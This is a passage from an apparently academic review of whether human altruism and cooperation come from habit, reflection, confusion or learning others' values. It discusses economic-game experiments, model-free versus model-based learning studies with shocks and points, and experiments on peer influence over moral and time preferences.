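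The evidence on haste therefore counts against the claim that people are cooperative by intuition and selfish on reflection. It counts less strongly against the claim that cooperation is a habit, because people given time to plan may not work out the selfish choice or act on it. Participants in the experiment by Isler and colleagues who had to wait took 33 seconds on average and still contributed more than half of their money. Bago and colleagues, whose work Capraro also describes, asked people to choose quickly and then gave them time to reconsider, and very few changed their minds. They may have wanted to appear consistent. But if people still choose to cooperate after thinking about it, the simplest explanation is that they want to, and those who think cooperation is a habit have to explain why thinking so rarely interrupts it.

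### From long games to short ones

Peysakhovich and Rand tried to create a habit rather than expose an existing one. They had 96 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In one group, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the other group, the chance was 1/8, and most games ended after one round.

Two cooperators earned 4 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and someone who cooperated alone earned nothing. A player who betrayed a cooperator earned 5 points in the long games and 6 in the short ones. In a long game, the betrayer therefore gained 1 point but could lose 3 points in each of an average of seven further rounds. In a short game, the betrayer gained 2 points and could lose only about 0.4. Over about 50 rounds per group, cooperation became common in the long games and rare in the short ones.

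Everyone then played several one-shot games with people whose earlier play they knew nothing about. In the dictator game, participants who had played the long games gave away 22.7% of their money, and those who had played the short games gave 9.5%. As trustees in the trust game, the long-game group returned 33.7% and the short-game group 22.1%. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting payments so that the cooperative group did not finish the first part richer. In the sessions where they asked about mood, they found little difference between the groups.

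The dictators knew that the recipients had also played the earlier games, so they might have assumed that the recipients were as kind or unkind as their own partners had been. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans. This time, the dictators knew that the recipients had not played the earlier games and had no decisions to make. They gave 27.4% after the long games and 16.5% after the short ones.

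This is the best evidence so far that learning what pays can change how people treat a stranger who cannot reward or punish them later. Participants also carried over something broader than a particular action, because giving away money in a dictator game has little in common with choosing between two buttons in a prisoner's dilemma. The effect was clear among participants who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but not significant among the 31 who answered all three correctly. Peysakhovich and Rand take this to mean that reflective people override the habit, although people who are good at such questions may also differ in other ways.

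It isn't clear, however, that the long games made anyone more generous. The experiment compared only two groups, so the short games may have made people less generous. In Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games, the average gift was about 28%, close to what the online participants gave after the long games. This suggests that the difference came mostly from the short games reducing giving, though the participants and the amounts of money differed. Participants also made their gifts immediately after the repeated games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

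A later experiment had 168 people switch between long and short games. They played 25 rounds with a 7/8 chance of continuing and 25 with a 1/8 chance, in either order. In both parts, mutual cooperation paid 4 and betraying a cooperator paid 5, so defecting was still the better choice in the short games. Before each part, participants answered questions to check that they understood the rules.

In the last round of the long games, 48% of people cooperated, and 40% still did in the first round of the short games that followed. A selfish planner who understood the new rules would have defected immediately, so this looks like a habit that persisted for a while. But people who began with the short games cooperated at about the same rate in their first round. The researchers suggest that these people brought the habit from daily life, where most interactions are repeated. It is also possible that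 25 rounds of long games had no effect on what people did next.

Later play favours the second possibility. Cooperation in the short games fell quickly in both orders, and it was lower overall among people who had played the long games first. A habit strengthened by the long games should have faded more slowly. The researchers think the change of rules made these participants more aware that cooperation was no longer in their interest, an explanation based on planning.

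The switch in the other direction is even harder to explain by stored values. By the last of the short rounds only 18% cooperated, but in the first round of the long games 55% did. A low stored value would have needed new experience to recover, but people cooperated more as soon as they heard the new rules. Habit could still explain this if people treat long and short games as different cues and already have a habit of cooperating in long ones. But then playing the long games shouldn't have affected how people played the short ones.

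These participants also played a dictator game before and after the repeated games. Their average gift fell from about 25% to about 19%, whichever kind of repeated game they had played last. Peysakhovich and Rand would have predicted larger gifts from people who had just finished the long games. But each participant had only about half as much practice at either kind of game, and had practised both, so the effects may have cancelled out.

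*Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Chang, 2024) found a more lasting effect. People who had played prisoner's dilemmas that supported cooperation later cooperated more in games where it was difficult to sustain, and the difference persisted for a long time. But the later games were also repeated. If players could still gain from each other's trust, a higher initial rate of cooperation could have sustained itself, because players whose partners cooperated had reason to keep cooperating. Habit would be a more convincing explanation if the difference had lasted in games where cooperating could only lose money.

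### Why contributions fall

When the same people play a public-goods game round after round, their contributions usually fall, as they did in the experiment by Khalvati and colleagues. Contributions could fall because a habit fades, because people correct a mistake, or because they react to what others do.

A habit of contributing might fade slowly, because a player's own choice has only a small effect on their earnings. In the game with 40 pence, a player who contributes 10 pence less earns 5 pence more. If the other three contribute 40 pence more between them, the player earns 20 pence more. A learner who stores only how much each choice has earned will find it hard to detect the 5 pence among changes of this size, and may need many rounds to learn that contributing loses money.

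According to the confusion hypothesis, people contribute because they wrongly believe that it earns them more, and contribute less as they learn that it doesn't. The low scores on the comprehension questions make this plausible. But if confusion were the main reason for contributing, people who understood the game should contribute much less than people who didn't. Isler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups with any of the three sets of instructions. They asked the questions after the decision, so some participants may have worked out the answers too late to use them. Even so, participants as a group contributed more than half of their money on reflection, and many of them knew what this cost, so confusion seems unlikely to explain all of their contributions.

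Conditional cooperation can explain the decline even if the players' understanding of the game does not change. A conditional cooperator is willing to contribute if others do. Suppose one member of a group of four never contributes, while the other three start by contributing 20 pence and then match the average contribution of the rest of the group in the previous round. In the second round, each of the three gives (20 + 20 + 0)/3 = 13.3 pence. They each give 8.9 pence in the third round, 5.9 in the fourth and 4.0 in the fifth. Contributions can also fall when nobody refuses to contribute. If all four start at 20 pence and each then gives a tenth less than the others' average in the previous round, each gives less than 8 pence by the tenth round.

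None of these players has learned anything new about the payoffs or become less willing to return a favour. This is the main reply to the confusion hypothesis, and one-shot games run by Gächter and colleagues independently support it. The participants had shown that they understood the payoffs, and they still cooperated more when they expected their partner to cooperate.

But conditional cooperation describes what people do without explaining why. They might care about fairness, or they might have learned from years of dealing with the same people to start generously and then match what they receive. So although the pattern is good evidence that people aren't cooperating out of confusion, it is only weak evidence that they aren't cooperating out of habit.

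Experimenters can remove other people's welfare from the game by replacing the partners with computers. If someone still gives up money when nobody receives it, concern for the partner can't be the reason. They may be confused, or they may be acting out of habit, which doesn't depend on whether anyone else benefits. A test with computer partners can therefore show how much people would cooperate without any concern for others, but it can't show that this cooperation comes from confusion.

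*Facing the Grim Truth* describes repeated prisoner's dilemmas played against robots. Some participants had a persistent bias towards cooperation, which was associated with non-cognitive traits, whereas cognitive ability was associated with how close to optimal their play was. If the bias came simply from misunderstanding the game, we would expect it to be associated with cognitive ability too. However, cooperating with a robot can benefit the player in a repeated game, so the bias may not have come from altruism. A one-shot game would be a cleaner test of that.

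Experience may also have weakened the effect of haste. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports four experiments that failed to find the effect among online workers. Rand and his colleagues had already noticed the effect shrinking in their own studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and it eventually disappeared. In April 2013 the typical American worker there reported having played ten public-goods games. In the earlier example, a habitual cooperator first defected after nine one-shot games, so ten could be enough to weaken a habit. But an effect that was never real would also disappear as researchers ran more studies. Only 14% of Isler and his colleagues' participants had played such games before, and even in this mostly inexperienced sample the evidence was mixed. A large dictator-game study of the general population in Norway found no effect of haste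 at any level of experience.

### A fading habit is still a habit

The habit view predicts that cooperation will decline, so the decline doesn't count against it. A rat with a habit of pressing a lever also gives up a while after the food stops coming, but its earlier pressing was still a habit. The decline isn't strong evidence for the habit view either, since confusion and conditional cooperation also predict it.

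If people cooperate out of habit, their cooperation should recover when the conditions that produced the habit return. But if they cooperated because they misunderstood the payoffs, then once they understand that contributing loses money, they should not forget it after a month of ordinary life. One study brought people to the laboratory twice to share money with anonymous strangers, and concluded that experience of such dealings reduces intuitive cooperation. To separate a habit from a corrected mistake, an experiment would have to vary the length of the interval between sessions and what people did during it. If cooperation recovered more among people who had cooperated profitably during the interval, and they still answered questions about the payoffs correctly, confusion could not explain the recovery.

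The results are hard to explain with the simplest version of built-in concern, in which people attach a fixed weight to a stranger's payoff. Fifty rounds of short games shouldn't change that weight, yet people who had played them gave much less to strangers who had nothing to do with those games. A concern that depends on how others behave fits the decline within a group better, but it fits the online dictator game less well, because the recipient there had not treated anyone well or badly.

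The experiment with 168 people also contains some evidence for a more stable motive. Participants who gave something in the dictator game at the start cooperated more than the others in the short games, where self-interest gave no reason to cooperate. In the long games, where it did, the two groups cooperated equally. The groups therefore already differed in some way before they had any practice. The difference could be concern for others, or a habit that some people had learned more thoroughly outside the laboratory. An hour-long experiment can't separate these explanations, because the learning that matters on the habit view takes years.

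The carry-over experiments don't separate the habit view from the inference view either. Players in the long games earned more by cooperating and also saw many others cooperate. Their later generosity might have come from the rewards, or from what they inferred about what people in that setting value and how one ought to behave there. Peysakhovich and Rand favour the explanation that people internalise a norm, which could involve both reward and inference. Separating the two would require some participants to watch cooperative games without earning anything, and others to earn the same rewards without seeing what their partners did.

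## How people learn when the outcome falls to someone else

Experiments on haste and practice measure how much people give, so they can detect a habit of helping only indirectly. Neuroscientists can estimate more directly how much someone's choices depend on stored values (model-free learning) and how much on looking ahead (model-based learning). If Seymour and his colleagues are right that much altruism is habitual, choices that affect other people should depend heavily on stored values.

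### The two-step task

Researchers usually separate the two kinds of learning with the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues (2011) used to study how people earn rewards for themselves. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) adapted the task to painful electric shocks. Participants tried to prevent shocks to themselves in some blocks of trials and to a stranger in others.

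Each trial begins with a choice between two images, A and B. Image A leads to a blue zone about 70% of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, while B does the reverse. Inside the zone, the participant chooses between two pictures and finds out whether the choice results in a shock. The chance of a shock from each picture drifts over time, so there is always something new to learn.

Suppose a participant chooses A, which usually leads to the blue zone, but lands in the yellow zone and gets a shock there. A model-free learner has stored only that a shock followed A, so it lowers the value of A and is more likely to try B next. A model-based learner knows that the shock came from the yellow zone and that B usually leads there, so it is more likely to choose A again. If the shock had come in the blue zone, both learners would be more likely to switch to B, so only the rare transitions distinguish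 them.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual zone, shock | Switches | Switches |
| Usual zone, no shock | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare zone, shock | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare zone, no shock | Repeats | Switches |

Most people do some of both, so researchers estimate a weight between 0 (only stored values) and 1 (only looking ahead). Suppose the better picture in the blue zone avoids a shock 80% of the time and the better one in the yellow zone 30% of the time. Looking ahead gives A a value of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 and B a value of 0.45. But after some bad luck with A, the stored values might be 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. With a weight of 0.55 on looking ahead, the combined values are 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B. With a weight of 0.45, they are 0.51 and 0.53, so B has the higher value.

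### Avoiding shocks to a stranger

These two weights are the averages Lockwood and colleagues found, 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. As the example suggests, a difference of this size changes the preferred choice only when the options are close. The estimates come from 36 people, who made 9,792 choices in total. They saw only the stranger's gloved hand waving from behind a door, so they had no reputation to protect. They knew that at the end of the session each person would receive a tenth of the shocks collected for them.

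A lower weight could mean either that people relied more on stored values or that they planned less. The pattern of repeating and switching points to the first explanation. The previous outcome had a stronger effect on choices for the stranger, whichever transition had occurred, while the model-based pattern did not change reliably. The data were about five times as likely if model-based influence was the same for both recipients as if it differed.

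Almost all of the difference came from trials that followed a shock. Participants were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger than one that had just hurt themselves, but equally likely to repeat a choice that had avoided a shock for either person. Lockwood and her colleagues argue that this rules out simple inattention, since an inattentive person should respond less to the stranger's shocks. They accept that hurting someone else might distract people or make them less certain what to do, which could also make their choices look more model-free.

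The result partly fits the habit view, because stored values clearly affected how people treated a stranger. But a habit of helping is supposed to continue after helping is no longer rewarded, and these participants were quick to switch after a single bad outcome. Stored values can produce either pattern, depending on how fast they change. The participants' moral judgments also suggest that they still considered consequences. They rated how wrong 23 harmful acts were, and those who switched more after hurting the stranger gave more weight to how much suffering an act would cause, but not significantly more to how unpleasant it would be to perform.

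In brain scans, some signals depended on whether the participant or a stranger would receive the shock. The researchers counted no shock as 1 and a shock as 0, so a positive prediction error meant that the outcome was better than expected. Activity in the ventral striatum, which tracks prediction errors in many studies of reward, rose about equally with them for both recipients. But in a cluster in the thalamus that extended into the caudate, activity rose with prediction errors for the stranger and fell with prediction errors for the participant. The evidence is weaker for the caudate, where the difference was not significant when the researchers tested it separately. The thalamus also responds to pain, including other people's, so part of the signal may be a reaction to the stranger's shocks.

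### Earning points for a stranger

Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, got a different result with 92 people. Participants earned points, worth real money, for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. In each trial they chose between two spaceships, each of which went to a different planet, and collected points where they landed. There were two pairs of ships, and both pairs went to the same two planets.

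Each ship always flew to the same planet, so this version had no rare transitions. Instead, the two kinds of learning led to different choices when the pair of ships changed. Suppose a player takes the orange ship to the purple planet and earns 5 points. The player then gets the other pair, takes the green ship to the red planet and earns 8. When the first pair returns, a model-based player takes the cyan ship, because it also goes to the red planet. A model-free player takes the orange ship again, because the 8 points raised only the stored value of the green one.

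Players averaged 662 points for themselves and 624 for the stranger, a difference worth less than two Hong Kong dollars. Both kinds of learning had less influence on choices made for the stranger. The regression coefficients imply that model-based influence fell by about a third, from 0.50 to 0.33, and model-free influence by nearly half, from 0.17 to 0.09.

Huang and her colleagues then fitted a model that also used response times, in which the weight on looking ahead fell from 0.37 for oneself to 0.24 for the stranger. The weight on stored values did not change, but the learning rate fell from 0.65 to 0.57. If a planet suddenly starts giving larger rewards, a player's stored value moves 88% of the way to the new value in two visits at the higher rate, and 82% at the lower rate. So players seem to have relied on stored values about as much for the stranger as for themselves, but kept those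 values slightly less up to date.

The researchers' explanation is that planning takes effort, and people are less willing to make that effort for a stranger. Participants who divided hypothetical money more generously also had a smaller gap between the model-based weights for themselves and for the stranger, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so generosity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the gap. A smaller gap could also mean that generous people plan less for themselves. *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning* (Oguchi, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that selfish people relied more on model-based learning than prosocial people did, even when no one else was involved. We would expect this if prosocial people rely more on habit, although it doesn't show that habit made them prosocial.

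### Why the results differ

An earlier experiment with a similar spaceship game found no difference in planning. In *Prosocial learning* (2023), Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues had 36 people play for themselves or for a stranger who sat about a metre away, watched the screen and rated their performance. Model-based influence was 0.360 when people played for themselves and 0.364 when they played for the stranger, though the confidence interval includes a drop of about a fifth when playing for the stranger.

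Model-free influence differed significantly between the two conditions, but the researchers set this result aside because model-free learning was weak overall. They don't state the direction, but the signs of their other comparisons suggest that the influence was stronger for the observer, which would agree with the shock experiment.

| | Lockwood and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Navidi and colleagues |
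|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Shocks | Points | Points |
| Recipient | Anonymous stranger | Anonymous future participant | Stranger watching nearby |
| Does planning improve the outcome? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model-based influence for the other | No reliable change | Weaker | No reliable change |
| Model-free influence for the other | Stronger | Weaker | Probably stronger |

Two of these differences could together explain the results for planning. In the shock experiment, simulated players who only planned received as many shocks as those who only used stored values, so people had no reason to plan harder for themselves than for the stranger. In the spaceship games, planning earned more points, so people had a reason to plan harder for themselves. They might not make that effort for someone they would never meet, but would for someone sitting beside them and judging how well they played.

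The difference in model-free influence may depend on whether the outcome is harm or reward. Lockwood and her colleagues suggest that avoiding harmful actions may become automatic because most people learn early that hurting others is wrong. Failing to earn someone a few extra points is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. But if model-free influence was also stronger for the observer in the experiment by Navidi and colleagues, this explanation wouldn't account for it.

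These explanations are guesses made after the fact, because the experiments differed in several ways at once and two of them were small. A better test would vary the recipient's presence while keeping the same game and payoffs. Across the experiments, people used both stored values and planning when they acted for others. This makes habits of helping possible, but the habit view doesn't clearly predict that people rely on stored values more for others than for themselves. Daw and colleagues proposed that habit takes over when planning is less certain, but the route to each zone or planet was equally certain whoever received the outcome.

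### Learning from another person's rewards

Simpler experiments leave out planning and measure only how quickly people learn which choices benefit someone else. In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy* (Lockwood, Apps and colleagues, 2016), people chose between symbols with different chances of earning a reward for themselves, another person or nobody. They learned to benefit the other person, but more slowly than they learned to benefit themselves. More empathic people learned faster for others.

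A prosocial prediction error is the difference between the reward another person was expected to get and the reward they got. Activity in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain, tracked prediction errors only when the reward was for the other person. Brain scans can't show whether the region is necessary for this kind of learning, but Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) found in patients that damage to it specifically disrupted learning to reward others.

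Slower learning for others is not universal. Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021), in *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, compared 75 adults aged 18 to 36 with 77 aged 60 to 80. The younger adults learned faster for themselves than for another person, but the older adults showed no significant difference between the two. Compared with the younger adults, the older adults learned more slowly for themselves and about as fast for others. Everyone's learning rate was below the best value for the task, about 0.55, so faster learning meant better performance.

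Both age groups also learned to choose the better symbols when the points went to nobody. Someone who learns which choice benefits a stranger therefore may not care about the stranger, and may just like getting the answer right. *Dissociating social reward learning and behavior in alcohol use disorder* found, in a laboratory study and an online study, that a single learning rate for all recipients fitted people's choices best. How well people learned for others did not predict how prosocially they behaved.

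A high learning rate doesn't always indicate concern for the other person. Suppose a symbol earns a reward 75% of the time, and a learner has correctly learned its value as 0.75. After one unlucky trial, a learning rate of 0.8 lowers the value to 0.15, while a rate of 0.2 lowers it only to 0.6. Someone trying hard to help may therefore do better with a low rate, which averages over many outcomes. *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports this pattern. More empathic participants performed better for others but had lower learning rates for them.

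In real life, a choice often affects both the person who makes it and someone else. In *Differential Reward Learning for Self and Others Predicts Self-Reported Altruism*, Kwak, Pearson and Huettel (2014) had 102 people each draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card won or lost money for the player and, separately, for a children's charity. One deck was good for both, one was bad for both, one was good only for the player, and one was good only for the charity.

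In the third block of ten cards, players began to favour the decks that were good for themselves. They began to favour those that were good for the charity in the fourth. This is weak evidence that they learned faster for themselves, because the overall difference between the two was not significant. Players who learned relatively better for the charity tended to describe themselves as more altruistic. The correlation was 0.33 when 36 people who showed no clear learning were excluded, and 0.23 when they were included.

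### Generosity as noise in the decision

Some generous choices may come from noise in the decision process rather than from habit or concern. In *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015) studied choices between real sums of money for the participant and another person. They used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses an option when the total reaches that option's limit. The total tends to move towards the option with the higher value, which is a weighted sum of the two people's payoffs, but noise sometimes carries it to the other limit first.

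Suppose someone can give up $10 so that another person gains $20, and values that person's money a quarter as much as their own. Giving is then worth −10 + 0.25 × 20 = −5, so they would rather keep the money. Say this makes the evidence drift at −0.5 units per second, with random noise of one unit, and that they give if it reaches +1 and keep the money if it reaches −1. The chance that they give is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If they are in a hurry and decide at +0.5 or −0.5, the chance rises to 38%, even though they value the other person's money no more than before.

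Haste instead makes giving less likely when the person would prefer to give. If the other person gains $60, giving is worth +5, and haste lowers the chance of giving from 73% to 62%. This could explain why Kessler and colleagues found that haste increased cooperation when its benefit was small relative to its cost and mostly reduced it when the benefit was large. It doesn't explain why haste made prosocial people more generous and competitive people less generous in another experiment, unless people also start out leaning towards one of the options.

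Hutcherson and colleagues conclude that when people value their own payoffs more than others', some of their generous acts may be mistakes. They report that reward signals in the brain support this. Such acts are still altruistic when judged by their cost and consequences, although the person would have preferred not to perform them.

But noise can't account for all altruistic behaviour. The simple model above predicts that someone who put no weight on the other person's money would give less than half the time, and no more often when the other person stood to gain more. Noise also doesn't explain why people who had just played long repeated games would give more to strangers than people who had played short ones.

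### Where the aim comes from

In most of these learning tasks, the researchers told participants whose outcome was at stake and asked them to improve it. Helping required no sacrifice beyond effort. The results therefore show which kind of learning people use once they aim to help, but they can't show how that aim arose.

This is a serious limit for the habit view, because the habit that Seymour and his colleagues describe forms from the helper's own payoffs. But for a stored value to rise when a stranger avoids a shock, the stranger's outcome must already matter to the participant, perhaps only because the experimenter has asked them to improve it. Participants in the shock experiment rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own, which suggests that many of them had some concern for others before the experiment began. That concern could have been innate or learned long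 before.

*Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others* (2023) comes closest to the habit view. In it, Rhoads, Gan and colleagues found that people combined their own outcome and the other person's into a single cached value for each choice. Kwak and colleagues had assumed two separate values in their model. If there is only one, a person can't set aside the part that came from their own rewards when those rewards end, and may keep helping for a while because helping used to bring them rewards.

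A devaluation test could check this. Once participants learned that helping would now leave them slightly worse off and benefit only the other person, those who rely more on stored values should keep helping longer.

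## Does learning what others want change what the learner wants?

According to the inference view, people acquire the aim of helping others by watching those around them. People infer each other's aims all the time, but showing that they adopt those aims is harder. To test for this, experimenters have participants make choices, study another person's choices, and then choose again to see whether their own choices have changed.

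### Trading money against a stranger's pain

Yu, Siegel and colleagues (2021), in *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making*, used choices between profit and another person's pain. One option always paid the participant more but gave a stranger more electric shocks. The researchers described how much a person minds hurting the stranger by a number κ between 0 and 1. The harmful option is then worth more than the helpful one by

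(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

Someone with a κ of 0.5 will therefore accept an extra shock to the stranger for anything over £1. The threshold is £4 at a κ of 0.8 and 25 pence at 0.2.

In an online experiment, 100 people each predicted 50 choices by a peer and found out after each one whether they were right. The researchers had simulated the peer's choices, using a κ of 0.8 for a kind peer and 0.2 for a harsh one. Over the last ten choices, participants were right 78% of the time. Most then correctly identified which of two goals described the peer better. Of the 52 who had studied the harsh peer, 44 chose earning money, and of the 48 who had studied the kind peer, 36 chose sparing the stranger.

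A laboratory experiment with 68 new participants tested whether predicting a peer's choices changed the participants' own. They made 48 choices, predicted the choices of either the kind or the harsh peer, and then made the same 48 choices again. The money and the shocks were real. The table shows each group's average κ and the price per shock it implies.

| Peer | κ before | κ after | Price before | Price after |
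|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.44 | 0.52 | £0.79 | £1.08 |
| Harsh | 0.50 | 0.41 | £1.00 | £0.69 |

Both groups' choices became more like those of the peer they had studied. Participants had little reason to conform for the sake of appearances, because they knew that nobody was watching their choices and that they would not interact with the peer or the stranger.

Yu and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model to test whether participants had simply copied the peer, choosing the kind or the harsh option more often whatever the amounts. The model had separate weights for money and pain, and a starting lean towards one option. After studying the kind peer, people gave the stranger's pain more weight. After studying the harsh peer, they gave money more weight and also started out leaning towards the harmful option. So copying seems to explain part of the change but not all of it. The contrast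 between the weights is less sharp than this suggests, because there was also a 79% probability that the kind peer's group gave money more weight, and an 88% probability that the harsh peer's group gave pain more weight. Practice may have made everyone more responsive to the amounts.

The researchers had left out ten people whose initial κ was more extreme than their peer's, which could create a false effect. People who score unusually high by chance tend to score lower the next time, so removing high scorers only from the kind peer's group would make that group's scores seem to rise. But the result held when the researchers applied the same limits to both groups.

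More seriously, Yu and colleagues asked about the peer's goal in one experiment and measured changes in behaviour in the other, so, as they acknowledge, they can't show that inferring the goal caused the change. They also measured the change straight after participants studied the peer, so it might not have lasted.

### Selfish examples work too

People's κ moved about as far toward the harsh peer's as toward the kind peer's. The group with the kind peer moved 0.08, or 22% of the 0.36 gap between them and the peer, and the group with the harsh peer moved 0.09, or 30% of a 0.30 gap. The sizes of the two shifts did not differ significantly.

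Adopting other people's values doesn't by itself make a group kinder, which matters for the inference view. Suppose everyone moves a quarter of the way towards whoever they watch. Two people with a κ of 0.2 and 0.8 who watch each other will end up at 0.35 and 0.65. They become more alike, but their average stays at 0.5 because one becomes harsher by as much as the other becomes kinder. For the average to rise, people must either pay more attention to kind people or be more strongly influenced by them.

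Seymour and his colleagues can answer that people watch those who do well, and that cooperators do well where most dealings are repeated. But if most encounters were one-shot, people who exploited others would do best, and the same process would spread selfishness. Yu and colleagues also found that people's preferences moved further when they were closer to the peer's to begin with. A very selfish observer may therefore learn little from a very generous peer.

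Bad examples may even have more influence than good ones. Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, had 32 people play a cheating game in a brain scanner. Participants saw a die roll and either reported it honestly or reported a different number, which paid €2 to €8 more. After making 50 choices on their own, they made more choices while also predicting what members of a group had reported. The researchers simulated the group's behaviour, making it mostly dishonest in one block and mostly honest in another.

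Participants cheated in 55% of trials on their own, 70% alongside the dishonest group and 60% alongside the honest one. Only the increase alongside the dishonest group was significant. However, participants always played on their own first. If people cheat more as they get used to the game, the honest group may have reduced cheating even though the rate didn't fall below its starting level. Cheating also took money from the experimenters, not from another participant, so the result may not apply to altruism.

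Benistant and colleagues also compared two explanations of this influence. Other people's choices might change a person's preferences, meaning how much weight they give to money and to cheating being wrong. Or those preferences might stay the same while the person also values doing what others do. The best model followed the second explanation, adding a bonus for cheating that depended on how likely the participant thought others were to cheat. The researchers conclude that learning about others' dishonesty did not alter people's established preferences. If kindness spreads in the same way, someone who became more generous in generous company should return to their old level after leaving it. Yu and colleagues' models did not include a bonus for conforming, so their results don't rule out this possibility.

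### Other people's tastes as evidence about one's own

Moutoussis and colleagues tested their idea that people treat others' tastes as evidence about their own. They had 738 people aged 14 to 24 choose between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one later. A standard formula gives the value of a sum R after a delay of D days as R/(1 + KD), where K measures impatience. Participants then learned to predict the choices of a simulated partner who was more or less patient than they were, and afterwards chose for themselves again. The researchers told participants that there were no right or wrong answers about their own preferences, and paid them based only on choices they had made for themselves.

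In the model, a person has a best guess about their own taste, with variance s². They also form an estimate of the partner's taste, with variance o². The partner is a different person, so the partner's taste is only indirect evidence about their own. The model allows for this by adding 2r², where r² is the variance of tastes in the group to which both belong. The person's taste then moves towards the partner's by this share of the distance between them:

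s²/(s² + o² + 2r²)

Suppose s² is 1, o² is 0.25 and r² is 1. The person moves 1/3.25, or 31%, of the way towards their partner's taste. The model measures taste by the natural logarithm of K. Suppose the person starts at −4 and the partner, who is more patient, is at −6. Before learning about the partner, the person values £10 in 30 days the same as £6.45 now. Afterwards, they value it the same as £7.71 now. If they had been much surer of their own taste, with s² at 0.09, they would have moved only 4% of the way, and the delayed £10 would be worth £6.63 to them now.

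The results supported the assumption that people are unsure of their tastes. A model in which a person's taste varies from choice to choice explained their inconsistency better than one in which they know their taste but make random errors. The Bayesian model also described the shifts well. But Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, cite the same study as evidence that patient partners have more influence than impulsive ones. The formula doesn't predict this, because the share depends only on the variances. People may also have thought that patience was more sensible, or that it would make a better impression.

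In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to how people divide points with others. They compared 53 people without mental health diagnoses with 50 people who had borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable relationships and intense emotions. Participants made 36 choices about dividing points with an anonymous partner. They then predicted 54 choices by a second partner, a simulation designed to choose differently from them about half the time. Finally, they repeated the 36 choices with a third partner, who had no connection with the first two.

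The researchers compared four models of how people connect themselves with others:

| Model | People expect the partner to be like them | People become more like the partner |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Yes | Yes |
| M2 | Yes | No |
| M3 | No | Yes |
| M4 | No | No |

In the models with contagion, as in the account by Moutoussis and colleagues, people change more if they are unsure of their own preferences and sure of their partner's. M1 best described the healthy group (estimated frequency 59%) and M4 best described the group with borderline personality disorder (54%), but many individuals in both groups fitted another model better. When the researchers fitted a model with contagion to everybody, the healthy participants' preferences still changed more than those of participants with borderline personality disorder.

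Healthy participants predicted the partner correctly 77% of the time and those with borderline personality disorder 73%, which was not a significant difference. Since contagion was weaker in the group with the disorder, this is good evidence that knowing what someone wants is not enough to make a person want it too. When participants could choose between 5 points each and 10 points for themselves with 5 for the partner, those with the disorder chose the even split more often, so weaker contagion did not mean less concern for fairness.

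But the partner gets 5 points either way in that choice, so someone who picks the even split gives up 5 points without helping anyone. In another example, participants could give both players 10 points instead of 10 to themselves and 5 to the partner, so they could help the partner without giving up any points themselves. Neither choice is altruistic, so the experiment is better evidence that people pick up each other's attitudes to inequality than that they pick up altruism.

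The evidence for contagion also depends heavily on the models. When participants chose between an even split and a larger payoff for themselves, the average number of even splits fell from 2.9 to 2.0 out of 12 in the healthy group, and from 5.2 to 3.8 in the other group. Partners could differ from participants in either direction, so these averages could hide changes towards the partner. Even so, choices changed in the group whose best model allows no change in preferences, and that model does not easily explain why.

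### A new value or a new means

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews whether people can acquire new ends, or only new ways of reaching the ends they already have. The main alternative to the idea that observers acquire new values is that they learn which actions get them what they already want. In an experiment by Najar and colleagues, for example, participants became more likely to choose a symbol after seeing another person choose it. But the symbols could win them money, so they may have taken the other person's choice as evidence about which symbol would win, without any change in what they wanted.

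This explanation is harder to apply to Yu and colleagues' experiment, because the screen showed the amounts of money and the numbers of shocks, so the peer had no better information than the participants about what each option would bring. But participants might still have learned something about what was acceptable, and behaved accordingly to avoid feeling guilty or foolish.

Rigoli raises a different problem for experiments in which people choose for someone else. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, 27 people chose between immediate and delayed rewards before and after making the same kind of choice for a partner. Their preferences moved towards the partner's. But they received feedback on every choice they made for the partner, and being told that a patient choice was right may work as a reward for choosing patiently. Participants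 in the experiments by Yu, Moutoussis, Barnby and their colleagues received similar feedback on their predictions. Reward could therefore have trained participants in all these experiments to favour the partner's kind of choice without adopting an inferred goal.

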